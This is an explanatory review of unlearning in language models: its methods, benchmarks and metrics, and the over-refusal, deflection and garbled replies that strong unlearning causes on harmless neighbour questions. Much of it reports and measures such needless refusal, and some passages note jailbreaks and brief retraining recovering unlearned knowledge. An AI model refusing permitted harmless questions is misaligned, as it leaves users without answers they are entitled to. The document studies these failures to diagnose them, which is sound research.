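# Over-refusal and loss of flexibility after strong unlearning in language models

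## What unlearning is and what rigidity means

Unlearning is further training, or direct editing, that makes a trained language model stop giving out chosen knowledge, such as the life story of a private person, the text of a novel, or laboratory methods that would help someone build a weapon. Developers collect examples of what the model should stop saying (the forget set) and adjust its weights, the numbers it learned in training, until it no longer gives the old answers. They usually also keep examples of what the model should go on answering as before (the retain set).

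Unlearning can also damage knowledge close to what it is meant to remove. A model that has unlearned one novelist may start to claim ignorance of others. The damage falls mostly on neighbour questions, which are harmless questions close to the forget set in subject, wording or form, and a broad exam can miss it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, unlearned hazardous biology and computer security from Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights. Its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, where guessing would score 25. Its overall score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. But its scores on the virology and computer security sections of MMLU dropped steeply, and it had lost introductory material that nobody meant to remove.

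### Why developers unlearn instead of retraining

Privacy was the first motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, but it is hard to erase data from a model that can reproduce them. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) consider someone who appears in a single Wikipedia article and doesn't want a chatbot to answer questions about them. They doubt that unlearning makes sense for a former president or a pop star, because information about such people appears throughout the training text.

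Copyright creates a similar demand, because models can reproduce passages of books they trained on. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), cites the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles.

The worry with hazardous knowledge is that people will misuse it. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal, can still extract the knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. They concede that much of this knowledge is dual-use, so removing it may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and they suggest giving approved professionals access to the original model. They also wrote test questions on chemical weapons but did not apply unlearning to chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh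 the harm to the model's general abilities.

In principle, developers could remove the offending text more cleanly by deleting it from the training data and training the model again from the beginning. The resulting model would never have seen the material, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of unlearning as matching that model's behaviour. Retraining usually costs too much. Even with the money, developers would have to find every relevant passage in trillions of words, and a model may have learned one fact from many documents. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack. Outside researchers cannot even begin the search for most open models, because the makers do not release the training text. In practice, people therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on a small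 set of extra examples, and they seldom have a retrained model to check the result against.

### The common objective

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything has, in a sense, forgotten perfectly, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and it is useless. Most methods therefore train towards two goals at once. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, gathered nine methods into one code library, and most of them fit the same shape:

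total loss = γ × forget loss + α × retain loss

A loss is a number that training reduces. The forget loss is low when the model no longer produces the old answers to the forget set, and unlearning methods differ mainly in how they define this loss. The retain loss is low when the model still behaves as it did on the retain set. Some developers use the ordinary training loss on the retained answers, while others measure how far the model's next-word probabilities have drifted from the original model's. The weights γ and α set the balance between forgetting and retaining, so doubling γ shifts it towards forgetting as much as halving α does.

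The retain loss protects what is in the retain set and may protect whatever resembles it, but often that is not much. To limit computation, Maini and colleagues draw one retained example at random for every forget example. When they unlearn 400 question-answer pairs in five passes, the model is trained on at most 2,000 of the 3,600 available retained examples. Li and colleagues collected harmless biology and computing texts as a retain set, but found that their method worked better with general Wikipedia text, because training on text too close to the forget set tended to restore the hazardous knowledge. As a result, nothing in the training directly protected the virology answers.

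### The main methods

Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the correct text more likely, and gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set, making each old answer less likely. It doesn't specify a replacement answer, and its loss has no lower bound, so a long run ends with the model producing gibberish.

Gradient difference adds a retain loss to gradient ascent. Maini and colleagues found that it did better than ascent alone, but it still made the model less useful.

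Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and trains it towards the better one. Zhang and colleagues kept only the worse replies, which are the forget-set answers. NPO pushes less against an answer as that answer becomes unlikely, and the model degrades much more slowly than under gradient ascent.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) targets the model's internal states rather than its answers. These states are the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. Training pushes the states of one layer towards a fixed random direction on forget text and keeps them close to their original values on retain text. The Zephyr result above came from a closely related method called CUT, which pushes the states in a direction meant to represent a novice's lack of knowledge.

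Training on "I don't know" replies is the most direct method. Developers replace each answer in the forget set with a refusal, then train as usual with a retain loss. Maini and colleagues drew their refusals from a list of 100 wordings. A variant uses full preference training, with the refusal as the preferred reply and the original answer as the rejected one.

Only the last of these methods, refusal-target unlearning, trains the model towards a set reply. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU are forms of suppression unlearning, which pushes the model away from its old answer or internal state without specifying a replacement. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, calling refusal-target methods "targeted" and suppression methods "untargeted". The terminology is not settled. Ren and colleagues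 use "suppression" for methods that only aim to hide knowledge, and they include both RMU and refusal training. A few methods fit neither group. For example, AltPO, in Dorna and colleagues' library, trains the model to give plausible false answers that it generates itself.

Refusal-target training teaches the model a stock refusal, which it may also give to questions it should answer. Suppression unlearning doesn't teach one, so its failures are less uniform.

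### What makes unlearning stronger

Unlearning strength is how hard training pushes the model to forget. Developers can raise it by increasing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), training for more steps, putting more weight on the forget loss or less on the retain loss, or enlarging the forget set. RMU also has a steering coefficient, which sets how far training pushes the internal states along the random direction. Dorna and colleagues varied the learning rate fivefold for most methods and thirtyfold for one, the retain weight up to tenfold, and the steering coefficient a hundredfold. Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the forget set, from 1 percent of a set of invented authors to 90 percent, removed over a series of requests.

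Developers have a good reason to unlearn more strongly, because gentle unlearning leaves facts that the model can still reveal. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, used NPO to unlearn the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster from a small Llama model, with training questions in the style of an older benchmark. The model still revealed 16 percent of the facts when asked directly. When the questions gave the fact and asked for the event, it revealed 92 percent.

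Stronger forgetting is not always better. When the aim is privacy, unlike when it is removing hazardous knowledge, there is a clear stopping point, which is a model that behaves as if it never saw the data. Dorna and colleagues penalise methods that overshoot this point, because abnormal behaviour on the forget set can itself reveal that the model was trained on it.

The same setting can also have different effects in different methods. Dorna and colleagues tuned gradient difference and "I don't know" training over the same grid of learning rates and retain weights. On their forgetting scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the best gradient difference model scored 0.97 and the best "I don't know" model scored 0.08. Much of that gap probably reflects what each method trains. Yuan and colleagues found that training on refusals makes the refusal likely but barely changes the probability of the old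 answer, which the scale mostly measures. We therefore learn little about which of two methods is gentler by comparing them at one learning rate. It is fairer to compare their trade-off curves, the sets of forgetting and utility scores that each method reaches as its strength varies.

### The forms of rigidity

Rigidity is a convenient umbrella term for cases where an unlearned model refuses, deflects, repeats itself or garbles its reply, but the original model answered suitably. It is not an established metric, and none of the benchmarks below includes a score for it. Researchers measure parts of it separately, under names such as "excessive ignorance" (Yuan and colleagues) and "neighbour perturbation" (Jin and colleagues).

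The definition must include a comparison with the original model, because a wrong answer after unlearning is evidence of damage only if the model answered correctly before. The Llama model that Peleg and colleagues used for the Challenger topic got only 51.1 percent of the retain questions right before unlearning.

One harmless question from the same experiments produced several of the forms: which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time? The original model correctly answered L. In the training data the word had appeared only in the forget set, and after unlearning most of the models could no longer handle it. The RMU model repeated the word "Answer" over and over. The NPO model confidently invented an answer, naming C, which occurs only once. The gradient difference model produced fragments about first, fourth and fifth letters without reaching an answer, which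 is gibberish or close to it.

Refusal is rigid when a model trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about ten invented authors gives the same answer about an eleventh, whom it was supposed to keep. Yuan and colleagues saw refusals spread in this way to most of the retained questions. Deflection means answering about something else. When asked about Britney Spears, one of Peleg and colleagues' models answered with the name of another singer, Gwen Stefani. That question belonged to the forget set, where a change of subject may be tolerable, but the same reply to a question about her first album would count as rigidity.

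A single reply can combine several of these forms, or mix them with a correct answer. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then repeated the word "work" over and over. All of these replies were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

A model that never saw the forget set will also invent answers about it, so confident invention needs careful interpretation. Yuan and colleagues trained a model only on the retained authors, then asked it about the missing ones. GPT-4o judged 74 percent of the replies to be hallucinations, meaning plausible but false. A perfect unlearning method would therefore produce roughly this behavior for forgotten authors. Invention about a retained author is different because the model was trained on the correct facts. One unlearned model, for example, said the fictional Yevgeny Grimkov had written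 five novels, although it had learned that he has nine.

Two narrower terms cover some of these failures. Over-refusal means refusing to answer a question that should be answered, or claiming not to know the answer. Over-forgetting means losing correct answers outside the forget set, whether or not the model refuses. The two overlap when a model says "I don't know" to something it used to get right. The example of Grimkov's five novels shows over-forgetting without refusal. A model that declines to write a harmless poem about a space shuttle is over-refusing, though it has lost no correct answer. The Eiffel Tower reply is neither, because the model answered correctly, but users would still find the reply unsuitable.

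### The test sets

TOFU, the "task of fictitious unlearning", consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers first train a model on all of them, then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. Because these authors exist nowhere else, training a comparison model without the forgotten ones takes little compute. Further questions about real authors and world facts test how far the damage spreads. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models. Its weakness is that its data is artificial. Peleg and colleagues object that newly added facts are not entangled with the rest of a model's knowledge in the way that real ones are.

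MUSE uses the same design. It trains a model on news articles or books, applies an unlearning method to remove them, and then tests whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether its training on the text can still be detected.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that models already have. The version that Dorna and colleagues describe has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. For the unlearning itself, researchers train on related scientific papers and documents, not the questions themselves. They usually use Wikipedia text as the retain set and MMLU to check general utility, meaning performance on broad tests far from the forgotten topic. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this setup.

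RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) targets 200 famous people, the kind of target Maini and colleagues had doubts about. It provides each person's name but no forget set, so Jin and colleagues have the model write its own texts about the person to unlearn from. The benchmark has 13,131 forget questions. Jin and colleagues also built 11,379 neighbour questions from the pages that each person's Wikipedia article links to, which makes RWKU much better suited than MMLU to detecting damage to knowledge close to the forgotten topic.

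The way researchers usually run MMLU can also hide refusals. Li and colleagues, for instance, don't have the model write a reply. They take whichever of the letters A to D it rates most likely as its answer, so a model that would refuse the same question in conversation can still get full marks.

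## How forgetting, needless refusal and remaining usefulness are measured

Researchers mostly use the same measures for forgetting and for damage, counting a low score as success on the forget set and as harm on neighbour questions. Few of these measures distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer or gibberish, and a model that refuses scores high on some of them.

### Word overlap

Yuan and colleagues point out that most earlier studies judged unlearned models' replies by ROUGE alone. ROUGE-L, the usual version, is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. Extra words don't lower the score, so in Yuan and colleagues' Eiffel Tower example, a reply that named Paris and then repeated "work" scored a perfect 1 against the correct answer, "Paris".

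Overlap scores also ignore meaning. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) scored several replies against the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A reply naming Marseille scored 0.83, because five of its six words match. The correct reply "Of France, Paris is the capital" scored 0.17, so on a forget question it would be counted as successful forgetting. On a neighbour question, a good answer in different words can score close to zero, as a refusal does.

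Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tested whether such scores reflect what a model still knows. They scored a range of unlearned models, tried to bring the knowledge back with jailbreaks, brief retraining and other attacks, and scored the models again. If a measure is good, models that score higher before the attacks should also score higher after them. ROUGE was the least reliable measure under most of the attacks, and extraction strength was the best overall. Extraction strength is higher when less of an answer must be supplied before the model completes the rest word for word. It is probably a poor test of over-refusal, because a model that opens every reply with "I don't know" may still complete an answer once it has the first few words.

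### Probability, truth ratio, entropy, similarity and entailment

Yuan and colleagues used five measures alongside ROUGE.

- **Probability.** Researchers feed the model the correct answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and average the probability it gives to each.
- **Truth ratio.** This divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one. On retained questions the score is one minus the ratio, with a floor of zero, so higher is better.
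- **Token entropy.** This measures variety: −Σ f(w) log₂ f(w) / log₂ n, where n is the number of tokens in the reply and f(w) is the share of them that are the token w. A reply that repeats one token throughout scores 0, and a reply with no repeats scores 1.
- **Similarity.** A small language model turns the replies from before and after unlearning into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score is how closely the two lists point the same way. It falls when a model adds invented material to a correct answer.
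- **Entailment.** A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another compares the reply with the correct answer. On TOFU's retained questions the reply must follow from the correct answer, so it may not add anything. On forget questions the test runs the other way, to detect leaks.

The table gives their scores for two models that unlearned the same ten invented authors. The refusing model was trained to prefer refusals, and the repeating model was trained with gradient difference. Both failed on questions about the authors they were supposed to remember.

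| Measure on retained questions | Refusing model | Repeating model |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Truth ratio | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Token entropy | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Similarity to the earlier reply | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Entailment | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Measuring probability largely fails to detect the refusals, because the model still assigns a fairly high probability to the old answer but no longer gives it. Token entropy gives "I'm not sure" the maximum score, because the phrase contains no repeated word.

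The truth ratio does not detect the collapse into repetition. The repeating model scored 0.58, higher than the two methods that kept working on this task, which scored about 0.45. A ratio of two tiny probabilities can be high even when the model can no longer produce either answer. Overlap, similarity and entailment are near zero for both models, so they indicate a failure but not what kind. Yuan and colleagues' entailment score was almost guaranteed to be low for gibberish, because their entailment model handled meaningless characters badly and they therefore counted every reply with a ROUGE score below 0.1 as a failure.

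TOFU's measure of forgetting, called forget quality, has the same weakness as the truth ratio, on which it is based. A statistical test compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a model that never saw the forget set, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as success. Yuan and colleagues followed one model through five passes of unlearning. After the first pass, the model still gave in full an answer it was meant to forget, and it failed the test. After the second, it produced gibberish and passed, with a p-value of 0.29. After the third, it produced much the same gibberish but failed, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴.

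### Model utility as a harmonic mean

Papers that use TOFU usually combine their scores into one number called model utility. This is the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on four measures and 0.01 on a fifth. The ordinary average is 0.72, which looks respectable. The harmonic mean is

5 / (4/0.9 + 1/0.01) = 5 / 104.4 ≈ 0.05

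TOFU is deliberately this severe so that a model that fails badly on one measure can't make up for it on the others. But once one measure has failed, the total barely responds to the rest. If the four good scores fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the total would fall only from 0.048 to 0.046.

The total also mixes questions at different distances from the forget set. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes it as combining results on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. Yuan and colleagues applied six measures to each of these three sets, so a failure on any of the 18 scores could bring their total to zero. The refusing model and the repeating model in the table both have a model utility of 0.0000, so a reader can't tell from that figure alone which one refuses politely and which can barely form a sentence.

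### Judges, repetition scores and win rates

Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE with Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, which they used to classify each reply as correct or incorrect, given the question and the correct answer. Six people reviewed 360 of the model's verdicts, and their own judgments closely matched them. All six reviewers agreed with one another on 96.7 percent of the samples. They saw the model's verdict before giving their own, which may have biased them towards accepting it. Switching to a newer Gemini model changed the results by at most one point.

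A judge of this kind recognises correct answers much better than ROUGE does, but it still groups refusals, errors and gibberish under "no" when it gives only a yes-or-no verdict. It would probably also accept the Eiffel Tower reply. If a model refuses but mentions the key fact, Singh and colleagues' judge marks the reply as correct. That is sensible when looking for leaks, but it would hide a refusal on a neighbour question.

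Judge models can also produce more detailed scores. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, uses GPT-4o-mini to score each forget-set reply separately for suitable refusal, leakage and naturalness. The paper's reason is that low word overlap doesn't show whether the model admitted ignorance or fluently made up an answer.

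To test general writing, Singh and colleagues gave their models instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests. Their repetition score measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences in the replies. A judge also rates replies from the original and unlearned models from 1 to 10. The win rate is the share of comparisons the unlearned model wins, with ties counting as half, so a model as good as the original scores 0.5.

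In one study, researchers unlearned facts about five historical events from a small Llama model. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, reduced the model's MMLU score only from 59.6 to 57.7 percent. But its repetition score fell from 637 to 101 (lower means more repetitive) and its win rate was 0.10, so the model was close to useless in conversation. After RMU, the repetition score was nearly normal, at 618, and the win rate was 0.37. The repetition score detects only one kind of failure, since a model can write varied sentences that are still poor answers. In a separate test on RWKU's famous people, training the model to prefer refusals raised the repetition score slightly above the original model's, but the win rate was 0.20.

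The win rate can also miss damage near the forgotten topic, because its requests are far from that topic. Singh and colleagues' own method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea". After JensUn was used to make a model forget ten people from RWKU, the model's win rate was 0.52, slightly better than the original, but its accuracy on RWKU's neighbour questions had fallen from 60.8 to 42.4 percent.

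### Multiple choice against open answers

Multiple-choice tests usually don't record refusals, because researchers compare only the model's scores for the letters A to D. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) uses this procedure for WMDP and MMLU. Suppose a model gives 97 percent probability to opening with "I", as in "I don't know", 2 percent to B and less to the other letters. The test records B instead of a refusal, and the model gets the mark if B is correct.

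The scoring rule can also change the conclusion. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares two reasonable rules for multiple-choice questions, picking the most probable answer letter and picking the most probable answer text. When researchers briefly retrained unlearned models to recover the lost knowledge, accuracy returned to its original level under the letter rule but not under the text rule.

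Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, made the broadest comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended answers. They used twelve methods to unlearn WMDP's biosecurity material from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. In one example, NPO and RMU both changed the model's choice from the correct B to D, so both would be marked wrong on a multiple-choice test. In open-ended replies, the NPO model repeated the string "@nate", while the RMU model wrote a malformed sentence that didn't answer the question.

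The NPO and RMU models had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy across the whole forget set, at 28 and 27 percent. Fan and colleagues also used an entailment score to measure how often open answers contained the correct fact. The original model scored 0.70, the RMU model 0.16 and the NPO model 0.02, and three judging models gave the same overall pattern. Fan and colleagues attribute much of the NPO model's low score to broken text generation rather than more thorough forgetting. NPO training had lowered the scores of all four answer letters and raised those of meaningless tokens.

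They found the same split in the abilities the models kept. NPO and similar methods held up about as well as RMU on multiple-choice tests, but did much worse at following instructions and solving arithmetic problems in free text. But on MMLU, one of those multiple-choice tests, the NPO model scored 46 percent and the RMU model 60.

In the open-answer tests, preference training towards refusals left instruction-following and arithmetic close to the original model's level. This doesn't contradict the result for the refusing model in the table above, because an open-answer test detects over-refusal only if its questions come from the area where the model refuses. Arithmetic is far from biosecurity, and Fan and colleagues didn't ask the model harmless biology questions in free text.

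Multiple choice is still useful on the forget set, where a refusal may hide knowledge that the model has kept. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) therefore recommends combining open, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. A model that has lost the knowledge should rate the four options about equally, whereas one whose training has only obscured it will still rate the correct option higher.

### Counting refusals

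The most direct measure of over-refusal is the share of harmless questions that a model refuses, but researchers more often count refusals of harmful requests. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) defines the refusal rate over harmful requests only, with higher being better, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score of 100 percent.

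Singh and colleagues measured refusals on neighbour questions by asking their JensUn model 400 questions about events related to the forgotten ones, each in ten wordings. Of the 4,000 replies, 3.4 percent were refusals and another 0.8 percent repeated refusal words in a garbled way. That is a small side effect for a method that trains the model to refuse, but the result may make the method look better than it is, because the model had been trained to retain its answers to these questions.

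A search for the trained refusal, "No idea", would have found nothing, because that exact phrase never appeared. The model refused or garbled 0.5 percent of replies about other space missions, but 9.0 percent of those related to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain. The overall rate was 4.2 percent, but about 12 percent of the questions drew a refusal in at least one wording. Singh and colleagues count a fact in the forget set as forgotten only if no wording recovers it, but they average over the wordings on neighbour questions. A neighbour question refused in only one wording therefore adds little to the reported rate, even though a user who chose that wording would be refused.

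### Honesty after unlearning

A refusal may be the best reply to a question about forgotten material. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines honest unlearning in a way that requires the model to stay useful and honest on retained knowledge, and to admit that it doesn't know forgotten knowledge and stick to that. The paper counts three kinds of reply as dishonest: confidently giving the forgotten fact, inventing a substitute, and claiming ignorance but dropping the claim when the user rephrases or presses mildly.

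Gu and colleagues' standard conflicts with the older goal of matching a model that never saw the data, because such a model mostly invents answers, which they would count as dishonest. Their standard also treats a refusal as correct only when the question is about the forgotten data, so a total refusal rate means little without knowing which questions the model refused.

The rejection rate is the share of about 1,200 hazardous biology questions that the model declines or says it can't answer, measured with and without a reminder to refuse when unsure. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase such as "I don't know" or "unable to answer". When checked against GPT-4.1-mini on 4,000 replies, the list caught 90.6 percent of refusals and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of other replies. These false flags matter little when a model refuses 60 percent of the time, but they are too common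 for measuring rare refusals. The list flagged 1.85 percent of the original Zephyr model's replies and 1.36 percent of the RMU model's, so neither model's true refusal rate is clearly above zero.

Gu and colleagues measure stability by asking a model that has refused whether it is really sure it doesn't know. They count a "yes" or another refusal as consistent, then multiply the rejection rate by the share of refusals that are consistent to get the rejection rate after two rounds. This is a fairly weak check, because a model that tends to say yes would do well on it.

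Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as a fifth option in multiple-choice questions. As a control, they replaced its text in some tests with "I like the weather in California." One NPO model chose the fifth option 71 percent of the time with either text, so it was choosing by position in the list. When they shuffled the options in another test, the preference fell to roughly chance.

None of the nine methods met the whole standard:

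- **Gradient ascent and its relatives** did the most damage. Four of the five reduced the number of world-knowledge questions that Zephyr answered correctly from 1,591 to 53. Their MMLU scores stayed between 42 and 46 percent, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the exam greatly understated the loss.
- **RMU and two related methods** preserved far more, and RMU itself answered 1,597 of those questions. But these models rarely admitted ignorance of the forgotten material, and RMU often invented answers instead.
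- **"I don't know" training with a term to protect retained answers** produced refusals over knowledge that was still there. On a second model it refused 15 percent of the hazardous questions, while multiple-choice accuracy on the same material barely moved, from 71.1 to 70.7 percent.

Gu and colleagues' repair method, ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), starts from a model already unlearned with RMU. They ask it 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons one particular John Smith has, with instructions to admit ignorance. They record the model's internal states just before each reply begins and average them into a refusal direction r for each layer. They train the model on the forget texts to reduce the squared distance between a layer's state and c × r, where c sets the strength. RMU uses the same loss, but with a random direction instead of r. A heavily weighted retain loss on Wikipedia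 text limits other changes.

The ReVa model refused 61 percent of the hazardous questions at first and 45 percent after two rounds. Ordinary "I don't know" training on top of RMU started at 63 percent but fell to 26 percent after two rounds. ReVa left world knowledge intact, with 1,592 correct answers, but instruction-following fell from 99 to 94.6 percent. ReVa depends on the earlier unlearning, because without RMU first, the model kept its hazardous knowledge and refused under 3 percent of the questions. Its honesty also declined under longer questioning, with refusals falling from 64 to 25 percent over five rounds.

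Gu and colleagues didn't test ReVa for over-refusal on ordinary, harmless questions about viruses, where a learned refusal would be most likely to spread. Their count of correct answers would reveal a model that refused everything, but it covers general knowledge.

### The minimum needed to detect rigidity

Benchmarks don't share one set of measures. Dorna and colleagues note, for example, that TOFU lacked MUSE's test for traces of the training data, and they built their library partly to close such gaps. To detect rigidity, a study needs at least four results, all from replies that the models write themselves:

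1. **Accuracy on the forget set**, in several wordings, to show how much forgetting the side effects bought.
2. **Accuracy on neighbour questions**, as marked by a judge or by people. This would catch the model that gave Yevgeny Grimkov five novels instead of nine.
3. **Refusals on harmless requests near the topic**, including ones with no single correct answer. Accuracy can't register a refusal to write a poem about a space shuttle.
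4. **Repetition or garbling over the whole reply**, which would catch the Eiffel Tower answer.

The original model has to answer the same questions for comparison. The results should stay separate because a single total would again hide which failure occurred. MMLU and the win rate can add evidence of damage far from the unlearned topic, but they can't replace any of the four results.

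## What the mathematics of the training objectives predicts

There are mathematical reasons to expect unlearning to cause spillover, meaning changes in the model's answers to questions outside the forget set. Some arguments predict gibberish and others refusals. No common unlearning objective rewards either response to harmless questions, and most include a retain loss that should discourage both. Most of the proofs concern much simpler models, so their conclusions depend on assumptions that may not hold for a chatbot.

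### Gradient ascent has no stopping point

The loss in gradient ascent has no lower bound because it is log p, where p is the probability of the old answer. Cutting p from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million, although by then the model would practically never give the answer.

Training pushes hardest against answers the model has already forgotten. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient sets the direction and size of each adjustment. For the score of the token being unlearned, its size is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.1 when the token has a 90 percent probability and almost 1 once the token has become very unlikely.

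Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to unlearn two of TOFU's authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell sharply. Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but they found no pattern in when to stop. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, add that models seem to unlearn different examples at different rates, so each example might need its own stopping point.

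### How NPO slows the push

NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent push on each answer by a weight:

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Here r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a setting the developer chooses. At the start r is 1, so W is 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. With β = 1, the weight W drops to about 0.002 once the answer is a thousand times less likely than it was originally.

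The protection depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, the same thousandfold drop leaves the weight at 0.67, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) found that in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, NPO's weights stayed nearly uniform at β = 0.1 and it behaved like gradient difference with a rescaled forget loss.

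NPO's loss can't fall below zero and reaches zero only when p does, so training slows down but never reaches that minimum. Zhang and colleagues prove how much it slows for logistic regression, a simple model that chooses between two labels by adding up weighted features. The distance the model moves grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO, where each tenfold increase in steps eventually adds about the same distance.

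The proof requires forget examples that share almost no features with one another, and at least as many features as examples. It also measures distance only by how the model's scores on the forget examples change. The theorem therefore doesn't cover harmless questions, although a model that moves less has less opportunity to get worse at answering them.

Zhang and colleagues tested how unlearning affects retained examples in a simulation with 200 artificial examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. Under gradient ascent, the model's predictions on the retained examples kept moving away from those of a retrained model, even with a retain loss. Under NPO with a retain loss, the gap grew slowly and levelled off.

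On TOFU, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as utility. Forget quality declined only at higher weights. The retain loss may preserve sentence patterns, leaving NPO to change the facts within them.

### Why a refusal can spread

Collapse explains why a model produces gibberish, but not why a fluent model would answer "I don't know". Yuan and colleagues offer a separate argument for refusal-target unlearning, based mainly on the close resemblance between neighbour questions and forget questions. If training makes "I don't know" more likely after a question about one invented author, it will probably do the same after a similar question about another. Suppression unlearning spreads similarly, making the correct answers to both questions less likely.

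Ordinary retain losses guard against the second kind of spread by keeping the probability of the correct answer high, but they have no term that specifically lowers the probability of a refusal. Because probabilities must add up to one, a high probability for the correct answer leaves less room for a refusal. The model can still refuse, however, because the answer has many tokens and a refusal needs to be more likely than the answer only at the first one.

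Suppose a retained question has a 20-token answer, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.98 when it has the correct tokens before it. Unlearning then changes only the opening (the numbers are invented):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the correct answer | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| First token of the refusal | near 0 | 0.55 |
| Each of the other 19 answer tokens | 0.98 | 0.98 |
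| Average over the correct answer | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A model that always picks the most likely token now starts by refusing. Yet the average probability has fallen by only 0.03, because the model would still complete the answer if given its first token. The ordinary training loss, averaged over the 20 tokens, roughly triples from 0.02 to about 0.065, but this is still small compared with the loss of 6.9 for a refusal token with a probability of 0.001.

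The retain loss does counteract the refusal here, since its gradient on the score of the first answer token has grown from 0.02 to 0.60. But averaging over 20 tokens weakens this effect, and training applies it only to questions drawn from the retain set. The example shows how a retain loss can stay low while refusal becomes the dominant response, but it doesn't show that this must happen.

Yuan and colleagues also do not prove the premise about similarity. A model could learn to refuse questions about one person while still answering questions about others that share the same template. Their experiments are consistent with the argument, since word overlap with the correct answers fell at nearly the same rate on the forget and retain sets during "I don't know" training. However, TOFU is a favourable test of the argument because all its question-answer pairs have the same format. To counter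 the spread of refusals, they add an answer-preservation loss, which directly makes refusals less likely on retained questions.

### The size of the first steps

Refusal training may also do lasting damage in its first few steps, before the retain loss has any effect. Singh and colleagues designed JensUn to address this problem. Its forget loss trains the model to output "No idea", repeated to the length of the old answer, and its retain loss trains the model to match the original model's next-token probabilities on retained text.

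Both losses use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The more common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a single target token, it is the ordinary training loss, −log q, where q is the token's probability, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it never exceeds log 2.

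Singh and colleagues prove a lemma about the gradient with respect to the model's token scores. Adding up the sizes of its entries gives

Kullback-Leibler: 2(1 − q)

Jensen-Shannon: q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

The first formula has a simple explanation. Training raises the refusal token's score in proportion to 1 − q and lowers all the other scores by the same total. In the second formula, the extra factor q makes the push small when the refusal is still unlikely:

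| Probability q of the refusal token | Kullback-Leibler gradient | Jensen-Shannon gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

At the start of training, a normal model gives "No idea" a very low probability as an answer to a factual question, so the gradient of the Kullback-Leibler loss starts near its maximum. The retain loss does not yet counteract it, because that loss compares the model with the original, and its gradient is zero while the two are identical. The gradient of the Jensen-Shannon loss starts close to zero and never rises much above 0.31.

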